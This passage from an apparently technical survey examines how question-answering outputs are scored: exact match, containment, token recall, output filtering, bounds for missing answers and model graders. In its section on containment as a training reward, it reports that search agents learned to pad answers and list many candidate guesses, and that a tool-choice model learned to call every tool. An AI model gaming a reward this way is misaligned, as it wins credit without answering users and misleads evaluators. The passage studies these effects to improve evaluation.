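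| WebQuestions, Natural Questions, TriviaQA | correct answer within the first 20 words |
| MLQA (questions in six languages about an English passage) | correct answer within an output capped at 10 words |
| Three sets of arithmetic problems | first number in the output, or the first after "=" if there is an equation |

A five-word window is sensible when the answer is one word. It accepts "Paris, which is the capital" but rejects "Based on the passage, the answer is Paris". A twenty-word window would accept both, but it also leaves room for a list of ten two-word names. Every model had the same limit, so none could gain by writing a page, but a model that used all twenty words had more chances to include the gold answer than one that stopped after two.

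Containment scoring allows extra words around the gold answer, but it still rejects answers that use different words, including answers in the wrong language. On MLQA, GPT-3 scored 3.4% on Spanish questions but 24.7% when the questions were in English too. Schick and colleagues attribute most of its poor performance to answers in the wrong language, despite an instruction to use English.

### Agreement with human judges

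*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha et al., 2023) makes the main case for token recall. Adlakha and colleagues tested four early instruction-tuned models, gave them passages from Wikipedia and asked people to judge 1,200 of the responses. The judges accepted 961 and rejected 239. The last column of the table gives the Spearman correlation between each rule's scores and the judges' verdicts.

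| Scoring rule | Average score, correct responses | Average score, wrong responses | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Token F1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Token recall | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 as grader | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

Containment match had a correlation of 0.53, higher than token F1's but lower than token recall's. Partial credit for differently worded names probably explains much of token recall's advantage.

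The researchers recommend token recall as a cheap substitute for GPT-4, and for these models it was clearly better than exact match. But they analysed only correct responses that scored poorly, reasoning that exact match and F1 rarely accept wrong ones. That reasoning doesn't apply to token recall, which gave wrong responses an average score of 0.23.

The choice of rule turned the ranking on Natural Questions almost upside down. FiD is a small model trained specifically for the benchmark.

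| Model | Exact match (%) | Token F1 (%) | Token recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 46.6 | 53.9 | 54.5 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 41.2 | 50.6 | 54.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 8.8 | 19.5 | 48.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 | 16.2 | 58.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.6 | 9.8 | 59.3 |

The low exact-match scores of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are obviously misleading, but it is less certain that Llama 2 should rank first. Its recall is higher than GPT-3.5's but its F1 is much lower, so it must generally have used more words, and those extra words could easily explain its 1.3-point lead. This can't be checked against the human judgements, because four models were too few for a meaningful comparison of rankings.

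When models answer briefly, the choice between exact match and containment matters much less. Jiang and colleagues asked Llama 2 questions in a short-answer format about recent Wikipedia articles, before and after training it on the articles in six different ways. Without access to the article, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.5 to 5.8 points higher on containment than on exact match. The original model and its six retrained versions ranked in the same order under both rules.

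### Extra claims that nobody checks

A containment match checks only whether the output contains the gold answer. When asked where the band One Direction are from, GPT-3.5 correctly named London, England, but also mentioned Mullingar, which was true but not supported by the passage it had been given. The response would have received the same score if the second place had been made up.

Adlakha and colleagues therefore added a separate measure of faithfulness, the share of the response's words that occur in the passage. On Natural Questions, Flan-T5 scored 94.0%, Llama 2 69.4% and GPT-3.5 65.5%. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 had the highest token recall, but by this measure they were much less faithful to the passage than Flan-T5.

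Harmless words such as "according to" can also be missing from a passage, so these figures don't mean that GPT-3.5 invented a third of what it wrote. When people read 544 responses from the four models, they found 85.3% fully supported, 9% partly supported and 5.7% unsupported. The word count correlated only 0.50 with their verdicts. It is useful alongside token recall, but it doesn't distinguish padding from fabrication.

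### Three rules on the same tool outputs

Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, tested 15 models on 1,298 questions about data returned by software tools, such as lists of hotel rooms. They scored the outputs in three ways:

- Exact match ignored differences in capitals, spacing, list order and rounding.
- "Contains" accepted an exact match or any output that included the gold answer.
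- A model grader, Llama 3.3 70B, judged whether the output and the gold answer matched in meaning.

Exact match was the strictest rule and the grader was usually the most lenient. The researchers warn that the grader had a high rate of false positives, so its higher scores aren't necessarily more accurate. Even so, performance remained well below 90%, so wording can't explain all of the failures.

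The models either answered directly or wrote a short program to extract the answer from the data. The gap between exact match and containment was larger for direct answers, because the models added text that a program would not. The table shows exact-match scores on the easiest questions, which only require copying a value.

| Model | Writes the answer (%) | Writes a program (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 30.9 | 78.3 |
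| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 37.6 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 91.4 | 72.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.8 | 65.3 |

A model that can write a program to find a value can presumably also read the value off, so most of the first three models' losses in the left-hand column probably come from the form of their answers. The DeepSeek model's replies to about 500 questions averaged 1,044 characters, although the gold answers averaged six and the prompt asked for only the answer. One reply began with the correct answer, "20", and continued with several paragraphs of reasoning.

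Containment marks that reply correct, but it can also accept replies that don't answer the question. In another of the study's examples, a model was asked how many shoes were available in black and wrote a confused note about product codes without giving a count. The note includes the codes 13857994671980346845 and 16782429352695976508, which together contain every digit from 0 to 9, so plain containment would accept it for any gold answer from 0 to 9. A whole-word match would reject the note unless the gold number also appeared on its own.

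Kate and colleagues switched to containment to test the effect of asking for step-by-step reasoning, because exact match would have penalised the extra text. Reasoning helped on questions that required filtering or combining data. Some of that gain could come from the extra values a model mentions while reasoning. However, 14 of the 15 models did better without reasoning on simple copying questions, so extra text did not always raise scores.

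### When containment and a grader disagree

*R1-Searcher* scores many search methods by both containment and a model grader, GPT-4o mini. On most of them the two rules are within about ten points of each other. These are some of the results on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a benchmark of questions that require combining facts:

| Method | Containment (%) | Model grader (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, no search | 34.8 | 34.6 |
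| GPT-4o mini with Self-Ask | 33.6 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o mini with IRCoT | 49.2 | 11.4 |
| Marco-o1 with search | 44.2 | 18.4 |
| R1-Searcher, Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 65.0 |

IRCoT scores more than 15 points above Self-Ask under containment but 36 points below it under the grader. IRCoT alternates between written reasoning and searching, and Marco-o1 is a reasoning model. A likely explanation is that their outputs mentioned the gold answer before reaching a different conclusion or none. This can easily happen with questions that compare two films, because the reasoning will normally name both.

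The grader could also be wrong. Its instructions required a prediction that "fully aligns" with the gold answer, so it may have rejected correct answers surrounded by reasoning. Someone would have to read the outputs to check. Either way, containment alone is a poor basis for comparing these methods.

### Containment as a training reward

The weaknesses of a lenient rule get worse when developers use it as a reward, because training then favours whatever earns marks. For the model that was unsure about the year, the expected reward depends on how many years it lists:

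| Answer | Exact match | Token F1 | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1975, 1974 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 1975, 1974, 1976 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.95 |

Containment scoring favours listing as many guesses as possible, whereas exact match gives credit only for a single guess. Token F1 penalises extra guesses, but giving two can still have a higher expected score than giving one. For one-word answers, this happens whenever the second guess is more than half as likely to be correct as the first.

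Experiments with search agents, models that look things up before answering, show the same incentive at work. *MaskSearch* (2025) tried token recall as the reward for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which learned to add a lot of irrelevant information to its answers. The researchers then subtracted a length penalty:

$$0.2 \times \min\left(\max\left(\log_2 \frac{|o|}{8\,|g|},\ 0\right),\ 4\right)$$

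Answers became much shorter, but the model switched to listing candidates. This was possible because the formula applies no penalty until the answer is eight times as long as the gold answer. If the gold answer is a two-word name, the model can list eight such names without penalty. An answer 16 times as long as the gold answer loses only 0.2.

Performance with a model grader as the reward was 34.71 points higher than with token recall and 19.48 points higher than with the penalised version. The researchers measured performance with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and also used a Qwen model of the same size as the reward grader, so the comparison favours the version trained with that grader. The observed padding and listing are better evidence against the other two rewards.

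*ZeroSearch* (2025) reports that a model trained with what it calls an exact-match reward wrote very long answers to increase the chance of including the right one. Strict exact match would reject all such answers, so the description fits a containment check. The researchers switched to token F1.

*R1-Searcher* compares all three rewards by training the same Qwen2.5 7B base model with each one and testing the resulting models on three benchmarks.

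| Reward | HotpotQA, exact match | HotpotQA, containment | Average containment, three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 55.0 | 62.0 | 39.7 |
| Containment | 53.4 | 65.0 | 59.5 |
| Token F1 | 58.0 | 65.4 | 60.6 |

On HotpotQA, the containment reward produced the lowest exact-match score and the largest gap between the two test metrics, 11.6 points. This fits the researchers' remark that the reward often led to long responses with unneeded information. In their training logs, however, responses were longest under F1 and shortest under exact match. Those lengths probably include reasoning and searches, so they don't show which reward produced the longest final answers.

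The exact-match reward did badly on average because of the other two benchmarks. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite order with a model of the same size. Under exact-match scoring, the version trained on exact match averaged 42.2% across seven benchmarks, compared with 39.1% for the version trained on F1. It also scored higher on F1. Early in training, answers under the F1 reward were about 18% longer (a mean length of 2.85 against 2.42), a far smaller increase than the padding in the other experiments.

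F1 did poorly mainly because the model stopped answering, not because of answer length, since a missing answer and a wrong answer both earned zero. Subtracting 0.1 for a missing answer and 0.1 for a missing search raised the F1-trained model to 42.9%, slightly above the exact-match version. The two studies used different training methods and prompts, so we can't tell from them whether exact match or F1 is generally the better reward. Xu and colleagues did not test containment.

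The same failure occurs outside question answering. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a model to choose chemistry tools. It first rewarded only recall, the share of the required tools that the model called, and the model learned to call everything. Adding precision to the reward raised the model's F1 for tool choice from 32.82 to 95.38.

Recent work on search agents still relies on rewards that penalise extra words. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares exact match with two forms of token F1, one of which gives a minimum reward of 0.1 to a well-formed attempt that shares no words with a gold answer.

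## Discarding long or unreadable answers

The rules described so far either edit a wordy output or make the comparison more lenient. An evaluator can also discard the item. Some filters remove questions before any model answers them, and others remove outputs afterwards. Filtering outputs is much riskier because each model is then scored on its own set of questions.

### Filters on questions

A question filter keeps only questions with short gold answers. If $Q_L$ is the set of questions whose gold answers have at most $L$ words, the score is the average over that set:

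$$S_L = \frac{1}{|Q_L|} \sum_{q \in Q_L} \mathrm{EM}(o_q, G_q)$$

Lee and colleagues limited gold answers to five tokens for the open version of Natural Questions. Zhang and colleagues limited them to three words in their study of verbosity. They inspected samples and found no descriptive text in gold answers this short, so they could treat any longer reply as padded.

Such a filter tests every model on the same questions, so it can't favour a model by dropping the questions that model got wrong. But the score covers only questions with very short answers. The filter also makes token F1 penalise wordy models more, since extra words lower the score more when the gold answer is short.

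Some questions must be discarded for other reasons. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, leaves out 93 questions that the health ministry had withdrawn or for which it published no single usable answer. Every model gets the same 12,484 remaining questions.

### Filters on outputs

An output filter looks at what each model wrote. It may drop outputs over a length limit, or outputs from which the script couldn't extract an answer. Suppose a benchmark has $N$ questions, $K$ of a model's outputs pass the filter, and $R$ of those are right. The evaluator can count the other outputs as wrong or leave them out of the denominator:

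$$S_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{R}{N}, \qquad S_{\text{dropped}} = \frac{R}{K}$$

The score that counts failed outputs as wrong equals the score that drops them multiplied by $K/N$, the share of outputs that passed, so dropping them can never give a lower score.

Scores can differ greatly depending on whether unreadable answers are discarded or counted as wrong. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models and found this problem on three of them. In the most extreme case, Gemma 4 produced only two readable outputs in 1,000. Both were right, so it scored 100.0% with unreadable outputs discarded and 0.2% with them counted as wrong. Neither score is a sensible estimate of the model's knowledge of cybersecurity.

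Counting failures as wrong is especially unfair when the evaluator caused them. One of the audited benchmarks stopped every output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reached a line break while still reasoning, so the program recorded empty answers. Letting the model finish and removing its reasoning before extraction raised its score by 85.9 points.

Discarding wordy outputs is appealing when verbosity is the only problem, because it can recover a model's true accuracy. The two models from the earlier example both answer 70% of questions correctly, but their form acceptance rates of 0.9 and 0.2 give them exact-match scores of 63% and 14%. If each model is as likely to be wordy when it is wrong as when it is right, the filter keeps 90% of the first model's outputs and 20% of the second's. The new scores are 63/90 and 14/20, which both equal 70%.

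### A reversed ranking on Qasper

Data from Zhang and colleagues show what would happen if an evaluator discarded real models' verbose answers on Qasper, a set of questions about research papers. The scores below are for token recall, which extra words don't lower, rather than exact match.

| | Mistral 7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that were verbose | 63.81% | 13.00% |
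| Recall, all answers | 51.33 | 59.82 |
| Recall, concise answers only | 66.29 | 63.22 |
| Recall, verbose answers only | 42.85 | 37.05 |
| Rank among 14 models, all answers | 13th | 3rd |
| Rank among 14 models, concise answers only | 4th | 7th |

Claude leads by 8.5 points on all answers, but Mistral leads by 3.1 points once the verbose ones are gone. The overall figures are consistent with their parts:

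$$0.3619 \times 66.29 + 0.6381 \times 42.85 = 51.33$$

$$0.8700 \times 63.22 + 0.1300 \times 37.05 = 59.82$$

(Not every row in the paper passes this check. On NarrativeQA, Mistral's overall recall is lower than both of the averages it is supposed to combine.)

If a share $v$ of the answers is verbose, discarding them changes the score by

$$S_{\text{concise}} - S_{\text{all}} = v\,(S_{\text{concise}} - S_{\text{verbose}})$$

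The gap in brackets is similar for the two models, 23.44 points for Mistral and 26.17 for Claude. But Mistral was verbose almost five times as often, so the filter raises its score by 14.96 points and Claude's by only 3.40. Mistral therefore benefits from breaking the length limit on questions where it was doing badly.

The two new scores also come from different sets of questions. Of Qasper's 500 questions, Mistral answered roughly 180 concisely and Claude answered 435. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both models answered concisely, although this also favours easy questions and leaves few questions when there are many models. If 14 models each failed the filter on a random 20% of questions, only about 4% of the questions would remain.

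Discarding verbose answers doesn't always raise a model's score. In seven of the 70 combinations of model and dataset, verbose answers had higher recall than concise ones. For example, Claude 3 Haiku's recall on LongBench was 53.26 overall but 48.86 for its concise answers. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the filter by subtracting the same amount from every score.

The researchers made better use of the connection between length and errors by discarding a weaker model's verbose answers and asking a stronger model the same questions. On Qasper, replacing Mistral's verbose answers with GPT-4o's reduced the share of verbose answers from 63.81% to 16.60%. The combined system can be useful, but its score measures the two models together, not Mistral alone.

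### When dropping is harmless

Dropping gives the right score if an output's chance of passing the filter has nothing to do with whether its answer is correct. Let $a$ be the model's true accuracy, as before. Let $c$ now be the share of its correct answers that pass the filter and $d$ the share of its wrong answers that do. If the script scores everything that passes correctly, then

$$S_{\text{dropped}} = \frac{a\,c}{a\,c + (1-a)\,d}$$

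This equals $a$ when $c = d$. If correct answers pass more often than wrong ones, the score is too high. With $a = 0.6$, $c = 0.5$ and $d = 0.25$, the score is 75%.

A random server failure comes close to meeting the condition. *AusClinBench* left out 38 of its 7,952 results. A provider rejected one because of a rate limit, three timed out, 28 came from one of the benchmark's own questions that quoted an outdated clause, and six were replies the script couldn't parse. Two of those six came from Claude Sonnet 5.5, which gave one structured answer and then a second one correcting it.

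So few results were missing that discarding them, rather than counting them as wrong, hardly changed the scores. If the unreadable replies to questions asked without the policy text counted as wrong, Claude Fable 5 would score 81.0% instead of 82.2%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 would score 73.7% instead of 74.3%. Reporting both figures takes one sentence and lets readers judge the difference.

Even technical failures may not be random. A model that reasons longer on hard questions is more likely to hit a time limit on them, so dropping timeouts can remove its hardest questions. Failures can also be concentrated in a few models. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) studies Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many subjects, and couldn't parse 8.2% of responses. Most were empty outputs from DeepSeek models, failed requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro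 or crashes in two other models. One model, o1-mini, had no valid responses. The study treated unparsed responses as missing, excluded some models and questions, then counted the 90 results still missing, out of 12,412, as wrong.

### Rescuing the unreadable answers

The best way to find out whether unreadable answers resemble readable ones is to read them. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) came close to doing this. It tests what models know about the English and Kiswahili needed to teach young children to read. When none of six patterns matched a letter in a multiple-choice reply, Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the reply indicated the correct option.

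If the judge can't settle the answer either, the benchmark excludes it from the denominator instead of counting it as wrong. The researchers report the number of excluded answers beside each score and record how they scored every row. About nine in ten models had no answers that needed the judge.

For some of the others, the published counts show what each policy would have done:

| Model and language | Unreadable counted as wrong | Unreadable dropped | After the judge |
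|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, English | 69.3% | 92.2% | 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kiswahili | 58.5% | 78.2% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, English | 38.0% | 53.6% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, English | 26.3% | 27.3% | 27.0% |

All 34 of Claude's rescued English answers were right, compared with 95 of the 103 that the patterns could read. Only 15 of Qwen's 40 rescued answers were right, compared with 52 of 97. Dropping the answers that the patterns could not read would therefore have made Claude's score slightly too low and Qwen's nearly five points too high. Counting them as wrong would have distorted both scores more, lowering Claude's English score by about 25 points. These corrections depend on a single judge, which came from the same company as Claude, but the differences are too large for a few misjudged answers to explain.

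Other benchmarks deliberately count such answers as wrong. *JMed48k* does this for refusals and unreadable answers, partly to stop models from raising their scores by abstaining on hard questions. Suppose a model is right on 90% of 50 easy questions and 30% of 50 hard ones. It scores 60% if it answers everything, but 90% if it refuses the hard questions and the evaluator drops them.

That argument is strong for refusals but weaker for correct answers in an unexpected layout. A second pass over the unreadable replies, like the one by Lelièvre and colleagues, can separate the two, so the evaluator can count refusals as wrong without penalising a model for writing its letter in an unusual place.

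Dropping invalid outputs instead of counting them as wrong can change which model ranks first. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026), which tests models on a traditional Chinese system of fortune-telling, ranks Kimi-K3 first, GLM-5.3 second and Qwen3.8-Max third when it counts invalid outputs as wrong. Dropping them puts Qwen3.8-Max first and moves the other two down one place. The paper keeps the first ranking as its official result because the second depends on which requests the server completed.

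Comparisons within one model can be much less sensitive to discarding answers. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared prompts for sorting scanned documents into 16 categories. Mistral 7B gave unreadable answers on 2,771 of 38,377 documents, while gpt-oss-20b did so on only nine. The study first counted these answers as wrong, then recalculated accuracy without any document on which one or more of a model's three prompts had failed. Mistral's accuracy rose by about three points on every prompt, but no comparison between prompts changed direction. However, a three-point rise for one model could easily affect a ranking of models.

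### Bounds for the missing answers

An evaluator who can't inspect the missing outputs can still calculate the lowest and highest scores they allow. The lower bound counts all of them as wrong and the upper bound counts all of them as right:

$$\frac{R}{N} \;\le\; \text{true score} \;\le\; \frac{R + (N-K)}{N}$$

The gap between the bounds equals the share of missing answers, $(N-K)/N$. The bounds hold even if the missing answers differ from the others, as long as the script scored the readable ones correctly.

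The same method works for average recall. If Qasper's verbose answers were missing, Mistral's score could be anywhere from 23.99 to 87.80, and Claude's from 55.00 to 68.00. Claude's range lies inside Mistral's, so the concise answers alone can't show which model did better.

Bounds are more informative when the models' scores are further apart. In the English literacy test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would score at least 69.3% and Qwen3-1.7B at most 67.2%, whether or not their unreadable answers were correct, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 was certain to rank higher before the judge read anything.

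Data are *missing not at random* when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. Bounds with minimal assumptions remain valid in this situation but can be wide when much of the data is missing, according to *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026). The extreme cases that set the bounds may also be unrealistic. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages influence a model's yes-or-no judgments, couldn't read 7.09% of replies. The failure rate varied between the conditions it compared, and between models it ranged from 0.05% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 28.4% for Qwen3 30B. To bound the effect, *AMEL* counted every unreadable reply in one condition as one answer and every unreadable reply in the other condition as the opposite answer. It describes both extremes as implausible because all the failures would have to push the result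 the same way.

A less extreme method gives more weight to readable answers from groups with many missing answers. If only half of a model's answers to hard questions are readable, each readable answer counts double. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities, tried this along with the simpler methods. Its main result was how much a failure rate fell, on average, between two set-ups, and about 28% of the results were missing because of failed requests.

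| Treatment of missing results | Mean reduction in failures |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 72.9% |
| Reweight the rest | 72.9% |
| Count them as wrong | 55.5% |
| Bounds under a moderate assumption | 12.3% to 77.8% |

Reweighting did not visibly change the headline figure, but it can correct only for recorded features such as difficulty or subject. It cannot correct for wrong answers being discarded more often than right ones within the same group. The bounds allow for that possibility and still show a reduction, though it may be much smaller.

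Bounds also don't include sampling error, so a difference that holds throughout them may still be due to chance. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) tests how well models predict individual people's answers, and allowed each missing prediction to be anything from perfect to completely wrong. In 256 of 270 comparisons, one set-up beat the other throughout that range. After the researchers also allowed for chance differences in who took part, this was true of only 102.

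### Unreadable answers in a vote

Some methods ask a model the same question many times and choose the most common answer. Dropping an unreadable output changes the mix of votes, so that output can affect the result even if it never becomes the final answer.

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of weighting such votes. One method weights each vote by the model's rating of its own confidence, from 0 to 100. The script couldn't read 27.3% of these ratings, typically because it stopped at the bracket in text like "score) 70" and never reached the number.

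The researchers kept outputs with unreadable confidence ratings in the vote and gave them a default confidence of 50, because dropping them could change the distribution of answers. Suppose a model gives answer A 60 times and answer B 40 times, but half of the A outputs have unreadable ratings. If those outputs are dropped, B wins 40 to 30. If they are kept at 50 and every readable rating is 80, A wins with a total weight of 39 to B's 32.

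The researchers treated missing answers differently from missing ratings. An output with no readable final answer received no vote, which affected only 0.25% of the original outputs. In a separate test of whether confidence predicts correctness, the researchers dropped the missing ratings. Filling the gaps with the median rating for the same problem instead changed the results by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best measure stayed the same in every case.

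Another option is to count unreadable outputs as votes for a single wrong answer, which can lower accuracy far more than leaving them out of the vote. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) considers a pool of 20 outputs, eight correct and 12 wrong. If the 12 all give the same wrong answer, a vote among nine randomly chosen outputs is right only 20.5% of the time. If the 12 are instead unreadable, counting them as one shared wrong answer gives the same 20.5%. If they are not counted, the correct answer wins whenever the nine include at least one correct output, which happens 99.9% of the time.

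In experiments on real outputs, switching between these two treatments changed voting accuracy by as much as 49.11 points. Evaluators should record unreadable outputs separately, because readers can't tell which treatment a study used from a log that records only "correct" or "incorrect".

### Length and tests of uncertainty

Incorrect labels also cause problems for the many studies that test whether a measure of a model's uncertainty can detect its wrong answers. These studies commonly report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has lower measured uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless measure scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. AUROC depends on which answers are labeled correct, and researchers often assign those labels by applying a cutoff to a word-overlap score.

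Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show that random labelling errors do limited damage. Let $p$ be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and $q$ the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the errors have nothing to do with the uncertainty measure, their result simplifies to

$$\hat{A} - 0.5 = (p + q - 1)(A - 0.5)$$

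where $A$ is the true AUROC and $\hat{A}$ the measured one. With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.8$, a true value of 0.80 becomes 0.71. Every measure shrinks towards 0.5 by the same factor, so with enough data their ranking stays the same as long as $p + q$ is above 1.

Answer length can make an uncertainty measure seem to detect errors when it is partly detecting length, because length affects both the correctness score and the uncertainty score. Word-overlap scores such as token F1 mark long correct answers as wrong. One popular uncertainty measure multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, and since these are below 1, longer answers usually look less certain.

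Suppose half of a model's answers are long, and long and short answers are each right 50% of the time. Length then doesn't predict correctness, so its true AUROC as an uncertainty measure is 0.5. If the scoring rule marks every long answer wrong and labels the short ones properly, two thirds of the answers labelled wrong are long, while all those labelled correct are short. The measured AUROC of length rises to 0.83.

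Santilli and colleagues found the same effect in an experiment with eight uncertainty measures, four datasets and four models of about 7 billion parameters. They asked the models for "a single brief but complete sentence", so even a good answer usually contained words that a short gold answer lacked. Changing only the rule for judging correctness changed the ranking of the uncertainty measures. Counting an answer's tokens or characters was competitive with real uncertainty measures under rules based on word overlap or text similarity, but ranked last under the model-based rules.

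To see which labels to trust, the researchers had four people rate each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5 7B. The two model-based rules agreed best with the human ratings, followed by a recall-based rule. Researchers who switch to a model grader should not also use that model to estimate uncertainty, since its mistakes could then affect both the labels and the measure they are testing.

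## Grading by meaning and auditing string rules

A string rule can accept "the Big Apple" for "New York City" only if the nickname is on the gold list. A model grader, which is a language model that compares meanings, can accept it even if it isn't listed. The evaluator gives the grader a prompt containing the question, the gold answers and the output, and the grader replies with a verdict. Most grading prompts ask for a single word or letter so that a script can read the verdict.

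The grader needs the question because the question determines how much of the gold answer a response must include. If the gold answer is "San Francisco, California" and the question asks for a city, "San Francisco" is enough.

### Matching and judging unaided

Some graders get no gold answer and must judge for themselves whether an output is right, which is much harder. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compares grading with and without a gold answer, using Qwen2.5 7B's answers to the hardest problems in MATH. A rule-based checker supplied the true verdicts. The table shows how closely each method agreed with the checker, measured by Scott's $\pi$, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

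| Method | Scott's $\pi$ |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, given the gold answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, given the gold answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3, unaided | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

A model with 1.7 billion parameters that was given the gold answer did far better at grading answers than a model with 671 billion parameters that wasn't. With the gold answer, a model only has to check that two answers are equivalent, such as 1/2 and 0.5, instead of solving the problem itself.

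Mathematical answers are easy to compare, so the researchers also removed the options from two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, and had people grade 800 free-text responses. Recent matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human. Unaided judges did worse. More than 80% of the errors made by two of the strongest, DeepSeek V3 and o4-mini, were false positives.

These results apply only to questions with one clear answer. The researchers kept 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 from GPQA-Diamond after discarding those that made no sense without the answer options or had several right answers. Matching an answer to a reference can also be harder than verifying it directly. If a question asks for any graph that contains a cycle, a program can check the proposed graph for a cycle, but comparing it with one stored graph is difficult and would reject other valid graphs.

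Grading by matching was no more expensive than multiple choice, even with DeepSeek V3 as the matcher. The models wrote longer responses when they saw the options, often solving the problem first and then going through them one by one.

### Early graders and long answers

Model graders were much less reliable in 2023. For *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), Wang, Cheng and colleagues built EVOUNA, a set of hand-judged answers from five systems to Natural Questions and TriviaQA questions. They asked GPT-3.5 to compare each answer with the gold list and reply yes or no.

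On Natural Questions, the grader's verdicts were right for 93.6% of the short answers from the benchmark-trained FiD, but for only 69.5% of the long answers from Microsoft's BingChat. A containment match was right for 82.3% of the BingChat answers. The grader scored BingChat at 54.1%, the lowest of the five systems, while people scored it at 78.2%, the second highest. (The paper also gives a slightly different set of human scores, in which BingChat is still second.)

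These figures imply that the grader rejected about 35% of BingChat's correct answers, compared with about 6% of FiD's. The InstructGPT grader in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues made the opposite error, accepting too many unsupported long answers.

In another error, GPT-3.5 accepted a system's answer that didn't match the gold answer. The question was about the first chief minister of West Bengal. The system answered Bidhan Chandra Roy, but the gold answer was Prafulla Chandra Ghosh. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 relied on its own knowledge and overlooked the gold answer.

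Long answers were also harder for people to grade. Agreement between human judges, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 97.0 on FiD's answers but 84.9 on BingChat's longer ones.

### SimpleQA's three grades

The most widely copied grading prompt comes from SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of 4,326 factual questions. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) use three grades to separate wrong answers from admissions of ignorance. In the examples below, the question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the gold answer is "Wout Weghorst".

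| Grade | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Contains the whole gold answer and doesn't contradict it | "Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game" |
| Incorrect | Contradicts the gold answer, even with a hedge | "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" |
| Not attempted | Omits some or all of the gold answer but doesn't contradict it | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

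Under the second row, an answer that names both players fails, though containment matching would pass it. Hedging alone doesn't change the grade. If a model gives the right names and adds that it would have to double-check, the answer is correct, and a wrong name is still wrong with "I think" in front of it.

With $C$ correct answers, $I$ incorrect ones and $N$ not attempted, the benchmark's main score is

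$$F = \frac{2C}{2C + 2I + N}$$

The F-score, $F$, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds $F/2$, so a model with a score of 40% should guess if it is more than 20% sure. Wei and colleagues give a higher threshold, pointing out that a model always gains by guessing when it is more than 50% sure. They suggest subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer instead. With a penalty of nine points against a reward of one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

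The team read 300 of the grader's verdicts, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with two. In another check, a person answered 1,000 of the questions, and the grader rejected 56 of the answers, 15 of them wrongly. Those 15 were more than a quarter of its rejections, but only about 1.6% of the correct answers.

### Newer versions of the prompt

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the benchmark to 1,000 cleaner questions and looked for outputs that confused the grader. They graded each response ten times, with settings that made the verdicts vary, and read the ones with the most disagreement. Correct answers with extra information were among the recurring problems. They changed the prompt in three main ways:

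- **Extra information:** Only the part that answers the question counts. Anything else is harmless unless it contradicts the gold answer.
- **Several candidates:** A response that lists possible answers must settle on one. Otherwise it counts as not attempted, whereas an example in the original prompt marked such a list incorrect.
- **Numbers:** The gold answer now includes an accepted range, such as 8,199 to 8,365 for a figure of 8,282.

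The original rule for numbers needed replacing because it required an answer to be correct to the last significant figure, yet one of its own examples accepted "1.75" for a height of 1.73 metres. Adding acceptable ranges to the gold answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the 1,073 questions then in the set, so a model grader's results still depend on how the gold answer is written.

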